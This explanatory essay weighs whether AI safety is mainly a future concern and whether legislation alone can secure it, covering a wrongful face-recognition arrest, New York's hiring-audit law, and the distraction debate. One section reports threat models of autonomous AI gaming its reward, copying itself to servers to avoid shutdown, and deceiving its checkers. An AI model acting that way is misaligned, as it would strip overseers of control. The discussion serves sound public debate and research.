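# Is AI safety mainly a future concern, and can legislation alone secure it?

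## The two questions and the terms they use

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Researchers work on it in universities, government institutes and the companies that build the systems. Two questions recur in public debate about it. The first is whether the dangers that deserve most attention are already here or lie in the future, with more capable systems. The second is whether legislation alone can make AI systems safe. Legislation here means statutes passed by a legislature, not agency rules, technical standards, court rulings or company promises.

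### A wrongful arrest and an unsettled test

On 14 July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, aged 50, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where a woman had been using fake identification to withdraw money from banks. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) recounts the events as described in the complaint in Lipps's lawsuit. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social-media photograph as a potential lead. A Fargo detective then asked for a warrant. Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent nearly six months in custody before bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts and the authorities dropped the charges. By then, according to the complaint, she had lost her home and her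 car.

The software was only one cause of her jailing. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance pictures of the thief through the system. Part of her detention in Tennessee was for probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, and no court has yet ruled on her claims. With those qualifications, her case is an example of present harm, meaning damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people.

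The example for the question about law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software whose scores or recommendations substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit requirement took effect on 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

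It was hard to define what the audit should measure. Auditors had to compare outcomes between groups, at least by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that score candidates on a continuous scale, an early version of the requirement compared the groups' average scores, and a revised version compared the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither measure reliably detects bias, because both can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The revised measure would show no difference between the groups, but if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. The average scores can also be equal in this case if enough of the other men score very low.

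*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also left open whether the auditor should examine the software alone, the whole hiring decision it is part of, or some portion of that decision. Auditors without historical data could construct test data in several ways, which could give very different results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how one group of auditors derived its own criteria for deciding whether a system complied with the law.

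Auditors did run bias audits and publish the results. But the city required the audits before anyone had settled what the test was, and two competent auditors could examine the same tool and disagree.

### Narrow and broad AI safety

Whether Lipps's arrest counts as a failure of AI safety depends on how the term is defined. In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe from advanced systems, while in the broad sense it means preventing any serious harm from AI, including harm from ordinary software. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*. They call it the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They call the narrow sense the Catastrophic Conception.

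They argue that many researchers would say they accept the broad definition but work by the narrow one. An influential 2016 paper referred to "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world systems, which would cover a faulty hiring tool. But a 2024 study of the field, which they quote, describes its practitioners as interested in "preventing *catastrophic long-term events*", and another paper from that year defines the AI safety problem by the threat to human survival. Their evidence consists of quoted definitions and mission statements rather than a survey, so it shows that prominent people and organisations use the narrow definition, but not how many do.

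The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström draws the line differently. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he reserves "AI safety" for work on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He assigns problems such as bias, privacy and deepfakes to a separate field, AI ethics. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reports one of the definitions in between, the prevention of "unintentional harm to life or critical systems". That would include a fatal crash caused by a driving system today but arguably not a wrongful arrest, so even a definition that doesn't mention the future can exclude the Lipps case.

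Some of the disagreement over timing is therefore about what "AI safety" means. Two people can agree on every fact about Lipps's arrest and every forecast about future systems, and still give opposite answers because they define the term differently. On the narrow definition, "AI safety is mainly a future concern" is close to true by definition, since most of the systems it covers don't exist yet. On the broad definition, it is a substantial claim about where most of the harm lies, and Lipps's case is evidence against it.

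Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a field's boundary affects which researchers officials treat as experts and which projects get priority, so the choice of definition can shift attention from one set of dangers to another. *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay on the term, warns that a programme aimed at visible harm can overlook harm that nobody sees. A rejected job applicant usually has no way of knowing that software marked her down unfairly, so an AI system could do this to thousands of people and still pass as safe.

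### Three questions about the future

The phrase "mainly a future concern" combines three questions: when the harm falls, when action must start, and how certain the harm is. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) laid much of the groundwork for separating them in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers who contrasted "near-term" with "long-term" issues were mixing four distinctions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

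The timing of a harm need not match the timing of the technology that causes it. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could entrench inequality for a very long time. They also note that dividing concerns into "now" and "far future" encourages neglect of the five or ten years in between.

When work on a harm must start is a separate question from when the harm would arrive. If a harm would arrive in year *T* and preparation takes *L* years, work has to begin by *T* − *L*. For a harm expected in 2036 that takes ten years to prepare for, that means starting in 2026. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of people missing this distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied in 2016 with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems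 soon. Two other researchers pointed out at the time that Bostrom had not assumed in his argument that they were coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem already.

How certain a harm is and when it occurs are separate questions. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was partly claiming that the problem is distant, but he also doubted that anyone can do useful work on a problem so poorly understood. Present harms vary in certainty too. Lipps's arrest is documented, while estimates of the bias in a given hiring tool may depend on which auditor measures it.

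Extremity, the last item on Prunkl and Whittlestone's list, explains why some people are willing to work on uncertain risks. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is its most extreme form. Someone who thinks such an outcome is unlikely may still think preventing it deserves a great deal of work, because so much would be lost. Another person may accept the same odds but give priority to people who are badly off today.

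The labels are also out of date. Häggström notes that in 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI put the median date about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He proposes dropping "long-term". He says his sympathies lie on the safety side, but his point about language holds whether or not the shorter estimates prove right, because an event that forecasters expect within the decade is not long-term in any ordinary sense.

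### What "alone" asks of the law

To ask whether legislation *alone* can secure AI safety is to ask whether it is sufficient for safety. A sufficient condition guarantees a result, whereas a necessary condition is one the result cannot occur without. Working brakes, for example, are necessary for a safe car but not sufficient.

Evidence that legislation is not sufficient often doesn't show that it is unnecessary, and vice versa. If a law is in force and the systems it covers still do harm, the law was not sufficient, but it may still have been necessary or have improved matters. If people make a system safer with no statute compelling them, legislation was not necessary in that instance. After the Lipps case, the Fargo police said they would stop using information from West Fargo's face-recognition system and added oversight of such leads, Gulf News reports. One department's correction after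 a public failure is weak evidence of what companies will do when safety costs them money, which is what much of the dispute is about.

A fair reading of the sufficiency claim counts regulation as part of legislation. Regulation is the wider system that applies a statute, including rules, standards, inspection and penalties. Without it, the claim would be trivially false, because a statute does nothing until somebody applies it. The question is then whether a legislature can set up a regulatory system that works, or whether safety also depends on things no legislature can supply by voting for them, such as reliable testing methods. The main alternative to binding law is the voluntary commitment, a company's safety promise that no court or agency can enforce as law. In the United States, it also matters which legislature decides, because federal law can displace a state's rules, which is called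 preemption, without necessarily replacing them with equally strict ones.

### From a statute to a safer system

A statute makes an AI system safer only if six steps all succeed. The legislature passes the statute. An agency or standards body turns the statute's general duty into a detailed rule or standard. A test shows whether a system meets the standard. Inspectors check that companies have run the test and reported it honestly. A penalty makes evasion cost more than compliance. Finally, the company changes its conduct in a way that reduces harm. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 53 per cent of the time.

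Local Law 144 had a clear aim, but turning it into a rule and a test proved difficult. The measure of bias changed while the requirement was being developed, and audits became compulsory some 20 months after the council's vote. Delay at this stage adds to the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Legislatures with far larger ambitions, including the European Union's with its AI Act, face the same problem.

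Testing is harder for AI than for many older products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares it with the crash testing of cars. A car that withstands a collision at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers have a physical theory of what determines the outcome, so one test covers many untested situations. There is no comparable theory of what determines an AI model's output, so a good score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) may not predict how well the model performs in daily use.

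Regulators and developers have several tools for this link. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evaluations can form part of that evidence. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the developer's safety work. This removes one conflict of interest, but as New York found, an independent auditor still needs to know what to measure.

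Later links can fail even when the test is sound. A fine of $10,000 with a one-in-twenty chance of detection costs a company $500 on average, which may be less than the cost of the audit. An employer could also respond to a law like New York's by arguing that its software does not "substantially assist" any decision and so falls outside the definition, which would change the paperwork without improving anything for applicants. And a company may improve its systems because it fears lawsuits or losing customers, in which case the statute alone did not secure the gain in safety.

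### The public quarrel of 2023

These arguments reached a wide public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). A frontier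 model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Critics answered with the distraction argument, that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. The documents were less one-sided than the dispute. The pause letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. The first work in its footnotes is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, a standard reference for critics of present-day AI. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which is safety in the broad sense, though the summit's stated purpose was the safe development of frontier AI.

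There are three views on timing. Some people put present harms first because people are suffering them now. Others think catastrophic risks demand action in advance, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. A third group rejects the division and treats present and future dangers as a single problem. On law, some think legislation can suffice if it is strict enough, with outright bans if necessary; some think it is unneeded or harmful; and some think it is needed but not enough. A person's view on timing does not settle their view on law. Someone who fears extinction may doubt that any legislature can prevent it, and someone concerned only with wrongful arrests may think a good statute would be enough.

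## The case for putting present harms first

Some critics of AI think the harms it already causes should take priority over those that future systems are predicted to cause. The victims of present harms can be identified, investigators can often trace what went wrong, and police, companies or legislatures could act this year. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Many of these critics add that predictions of doom benefit the companies that sell AI.

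### The argument as its holders make it

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist, made a well-known case for this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (faked sexual images of real people), "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also list discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, management software that enables wage theft, and the often traumatic work of labelling data so that chatbots can avoid toxic output. They ask policymakers to rely on research into such harms and to distrust company papers that outsiders cannot check. For example, OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training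 data, but did not release or describe the data. They have since written *The AI Con* (2025), a book on how to fight what they call Big Tech's hype.

They are confident that the risk of extinction is imaginary because they think large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. If they are right, there is no extinction risk to weigh against a wrongful arrest. But they were judging the models of 2023, and anyone who thinks later systems can plan and act has to reconsider the risk.

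Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, criticizes the people who warn of existential risk from AI. At a conference in June 2023, she called such talk a diversion by people who had put large sums into AI companies, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). She also co-wrote the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which connects eugenics and promises of utopia with the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. We can't judge whether an idea is false from its history, so this part of her criticism bears more on whom to trust than on whether the risk exists.

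In the same month, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in a reply, *Nature and the Machines*, by Price and Connelly, 2023). According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that talk of doom feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), at Oxford, had made a similar complaint in May, pointing out that experts had been warning about the present risks for many years.

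AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, takes a milder view. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They mainly criticise the way longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected gain is a million lives, so the project ranks above a programme certain to save 100,000 people today. If the assumed future population is large enough, almost any present concern ranks below a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

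Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events, whereas those for coin flips come from observed frequencies. They add that, on many moral views, benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They also think the method favours dangers with short causal chains. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against some later threat to civilisation. They consider that path about as plausible as catastrophe from a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and say longtermists give it far less attention.

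These objections work best against arguments that count future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, so somebody with no interest in the far future could still rank extinction first. The 1 per cent estimate is still open to doubt. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts of AI are useful in the near term, but that the unknowns multiply so fast with distance that planning around later dates becomes impractical. This doubt does not depend on whose lives count morally, and it is probably where the two camps differ most.

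### How firmly the harms are tied to AI

A false face recognition match led the Fargo police to Angela Lipps. Without it they would have had no reason to look at a woman in Tennessee, so the software was a cause of her arrest. It was not enough by itself, since better police work would have made the match harmless.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to attribute to AI, because the image the system produces is itself the harm. Someone still has to ask for the image, and people faked such pictures with photo editors long before image generators existed. AI reduced the time and skill this takes. The cause of any one image is rarely in doubt, but it is hard to say how many would have existed without AI.

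Deaths linked to chatbots are the hardest of these harms to attribute. The best-known cases are those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two young people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Raine's death led to a lawsuit against OpenAI in 2025, but a lawsuit is an allegation, and suicide usually has several causes. If 100 million people use a chatbot that has no effect on suicide, and their suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, 10,000 of them will still die by suicide each year. A list of users who died therefore cannot establish that chatbots raise the rate. In a single case, the record of the conversation is better evidence because it shows whether the chatbot encouraged suicide or urged the person to get help.

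Biased decisions have the reverse problem. Statistics can show that a hiring or lending tool disadvantages a group, but no individual applicant can prove that she would have succeeded without the bias.

None of this casts doubt on whether these harms occur, but it leaves open how large they are, which matters when arguing that they should come first. Hanna and Bender give no counts for the harms they list. As Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, vivid cases are a poor substitute for counts because people judge how common an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. A case like Raine's may therefore lead people to overestimate how often such deaths occur.

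Remedies are also more readily available for some harms than for others. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in early 2024, the company took the feature offline for further testing. The Fargo police stopped using face-recognition leads from neighbouring police. But New York required bias audits of hiring software before auditors had agreed on what to measure, so the harm was known but there was no reliable way to detect it.

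### The distraction argument, premise by premise

One can accept everything above and still think there is room to work on catastrophic risk as well. The distraction argument is meant to rule that out. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstruct it in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
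- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on potential future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They are not neutral, because one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

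Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to a figure they quote from the 2024 AI Index Report. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have led to both the investment and the warnings. Extra money could also pay for work on present problems. This reply seems strong, at least until someone shows that investors responded to the warnings themselves.

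They are less convincing on the influence of executives. They point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and that executives have long dominated policy discussions through their wealth and position. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, which makes exaggerating them an odd strategy. Hanna and Bender's answer is that warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, a claim tobacco companies could not make about cigarettes. Bender was still making the point in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), which quotes her on companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power". In her account, the companies say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.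 Technology leaders reply, in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, that they are warning about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority now as well as later.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms. But they deny that talk of existential risk is to blame, and argue that such talk strengthens the case for regulation by adding to the list of dangers. Both may be true, because a company can invoke a distant danger to look responsible while independent researchers invoke it to demand binding rules.

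Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion consists of two episodes. Google's chief executive called Gemini's faulty images "unacceptable" in an internal memo that the press reported, which suggests that companies take immediate harms seriously when their brand is at stake. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which looks more like suppressing talk of danger than promoting it. Two episodes cannot establish what companies usually do, and a company that responds to a scandal may still prefer to discuss the distant future at other times.

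For the claim about politicians, they look at what governments did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and in 2024 vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. This was good evidence at the time, but it is now dated. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's record still counts against the idea that legislators can attend to only one kind of harm, because the same governor signed laws on both.

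They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because someone who starts reading about extinction may go on to read about bias. They acknowledge that some trade-offs are real, since removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and a research team that works on one has less time for the other. They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction could occur.

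That verdict leaves much of the case for putting present harms first intact. Swoboda and colleagues say they are reconstructing a line of thought, not attributing every premise to a particular critic. The evidence that people are being wrongly jailed is enough to argue for better rules on face recognition, whether or not warnings about extinction distract anyone. The distraction argument is needed only for the further claim that people should stop giving those warnings.

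### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the distraction claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

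They recruited 10,800 people through an online panel, balancing the samples for gender and ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Participants in each study saw five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, or five about immediate risks, or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

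Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they occurred. The existential headlines did raise the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. These are the changes in those ratings among people who read the existential headlines:

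| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if every effect were zero, they could expect three or four P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values correct for the number of tests.

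Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The P value rounds to 0.00 before adjustment and is 0.051 after adjustment, just above the significance threshold. The decrease is still some evidence for the distraction argument.

Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the same question in Study 3 and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, the participants in Study 3 were all American, so it did not retest the British half of the earlier sample. The paper's title is more definite, but the fairest reading is the one Hoes and Gilardi give in their results, that they found no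 consistent evidence of distraction.

Participants also started out less worried about extinction than about immediate harms. They rated AI as less capable of causing existential harms and thought those harms were less likely, though they judged the impact of both to be about equal.

However, the experiment measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, while the critics are mostly worried about funders, experts and legislators, and about years of news coverage. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both, and a parliamentary committee cannot hold hearings on both in the same hour. The results make it less likely that distraction works through public opinion, but they cannot show whether money, expertise or legislators' time has moved away from present harms.

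### Money, staff and legislators' time

AlgorithmWatch's position paper has some evidence on these. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The foundation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They also report that a fellowship funded by the foundation placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. In job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, they found substantial hiring for speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society.

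A great deal of grant money went to alignment, but the grants don't show where it would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to prevent extinction might have given to pandemic preparedness instead, in which case victims of face recognition lost nothing. The Heinrich example establishes access, but Loi and colleagues do not identify a measure on present harms that he dropped because of it. They also inspected the job advertisements informally, at two companies and at one point in time.

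The evidence on the other side has the same weakness. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that Google searches on AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving grants. Those organisations might have grown faster without the competition. Britain's 2023 summit did emphasise existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues compare it to climate summits, which give global warming priority over air pollution because warming is an international problem. That may explain the agenda, but focusing on frontier AI still left ministers less time for present harms such as wrongful arrests.

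A count of the AI laws enacted before and after 2023, sorted by the harm they address, would be more informative than any of these examples, but neither Loi and colleagues nor Swoboda and colleagues offers one. Such a count would need careful interpretation, since a short statute on deepfakes and a long one on frontier models would each count as one law despite taking very different amounts of legislators' time.

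Trippenbach and colleagues provide evidence about public attention that is uncomfortable for both sides. Their research comes from groups that want the public to mobilise against AI risks, including catastrophic ones. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces a choice. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. The scores are relative, so they don't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. They also don't show whether people would act on a message they found compelling, for example by signing a petition.

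They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. There is little sign in the search data that talk of extinction had captured the public's attention. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. This suggests that people worried about wrongful arrests compete for attention mainly with subjects other than human extinction.

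Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners who fear a catastrophe should talk to the public about jobs and children. If they do, concern about extinction will bring more publicity to present harms, contrary to the distraction argument. But it might not bring better remedies for those harms, because a campaign that uses a child's death to win support for controls on frontier models could succeed without changing the chatbots that children use.

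## The case for acting on catastrophic risks in advance

Many AI researchers want governments and companies to prepare for AI catastrophes before one happens. They give three reasons. Some harms are irreversible, so nobody gets to try again after the first failure. Safeguards take years to build, so work on them has to start while the danger is still uncertain. A small probability of a very large loss can also outweigh a smaller loss that is certain.

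In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue for acting on catastrophic AI risks in advance. *Science* published the final version of the short paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors, most of them computer scientists, concede that researchers do not agree on how extreme risks from AI would arise or how to manage them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Engineers have made many technologies safer by studying failures. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines fix the rest of the fleet. This works because a crash harms only a small share of the world's passengers and leaves investigators and airlines able to respond. Bengio and colleagues worry about an AI failure that would leave nobody able to fix anything.

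Their main example is loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which pursue goals and act in the world with little supervision. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score usually captures only part of what they want. The system may learn to maximise the score in ways they did not intend, or behave unexpectedly in situations its training did not cover. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could obtain money, gain people's trust and copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms already do. It would then be very hard to shut down.

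People could also lose control without any such behaviour. Once AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people, a company that pays staff to check their decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Armies and governments face similar pressure. Each might delegate more decisions than it would like, until people could no longer regain control of them.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that if a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything) poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. But this applies only to the first irreversible failure. Smaller failures may come before it, such as a system being caught trying to copy itself to another server. People could learn from these, provided they resemble the later danger closely enough and somebody acts on the lessons.

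### Starting before the danger is certain

Some of the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues want do not exist yet. Developers can test large models by trial and error, but they can't inspect a model's inner workings well enough to know why it gives a particular answer. More capable systems may also be better at producing false output that convinces the people checking it. Bengio and colleagues do not expect developers to solve these problems by training bigger models with more computing power, although that has often improved AI. Governments would also need technically skilled staff and agencies able to act quickly, and they cannot create either in a few weeks.

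Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concern safety. They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They note that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and say that decades could be too long for AI.

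Early preparation can still be wasted. Someone designing controls for advanced AI in 2005 might have planned for a kind of system that nobody went on to build. Training government staff and developing better methods for inspecting models are safer investments than writing detailed rules for an imagined machine, because they would be useful in many possible futures.

### Small probabilities of large losses

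The philosopher Huw Price (2024) treats the question as ordinary risk management. He wrote *Big bang, low bar* in reply to the *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

He takes two examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse.

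Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made the launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

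The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas AI experts disagree about a technology that does not exist yet. Price acknowledges this difference but thinks the bar for heeding warnings should be much lower for AI, because seven lives were at stake in 1986 and 8 billion could be now. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Airlines know that rate only because they have flown so many times, so nobody could show that a new technology is as safe. The figure is more useful for deciding whether a danger deserves study than for deciding what to permit.

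Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 20 years, and that the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The expected loss is 2 per cent of 10 million, or 200,000 deaths. Suppose also that another harm from AI is certain to kill 5,000 people a year, or 100,000 over the same period. The catastrophe is the larger problem, even though it probably won't happen. The two are equal if the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and at 0.5 per cent its expected loss falls to 50,000 deaths, which makes the other harm the larger problem.

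This does not yet tell a government where to spend its money. For that it needs to know how much harm each programme would avert. Suppose it has $1 billion, which could prevent 30 per cent of the continuing deaths or reduce the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth:

| Problem | Expected deaths over 20 years | Share that $1 billion averts | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 2% chance | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 |
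| Catastrophe, 0.5% chance | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Continuing harm | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |

Reducing the continuing harm is now the better use of the money, even if the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If the same sum could cut that chance by a fifth, the catastrophe programme would avert 40,000 expected deaths and be the better choice. The answer can also change for the second billion, because the first pays for the cheapest useful work.

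That is why the lack of safety research matters. In a neglected field, some of the cheapest useful work may still be undone. But extra money achieves little if the problems are too hard, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve them in time.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities used in such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound method for producing them. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as insurers count car accidents. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having observed a catastrophic strike, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the damage with physics. There is no comparable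 theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

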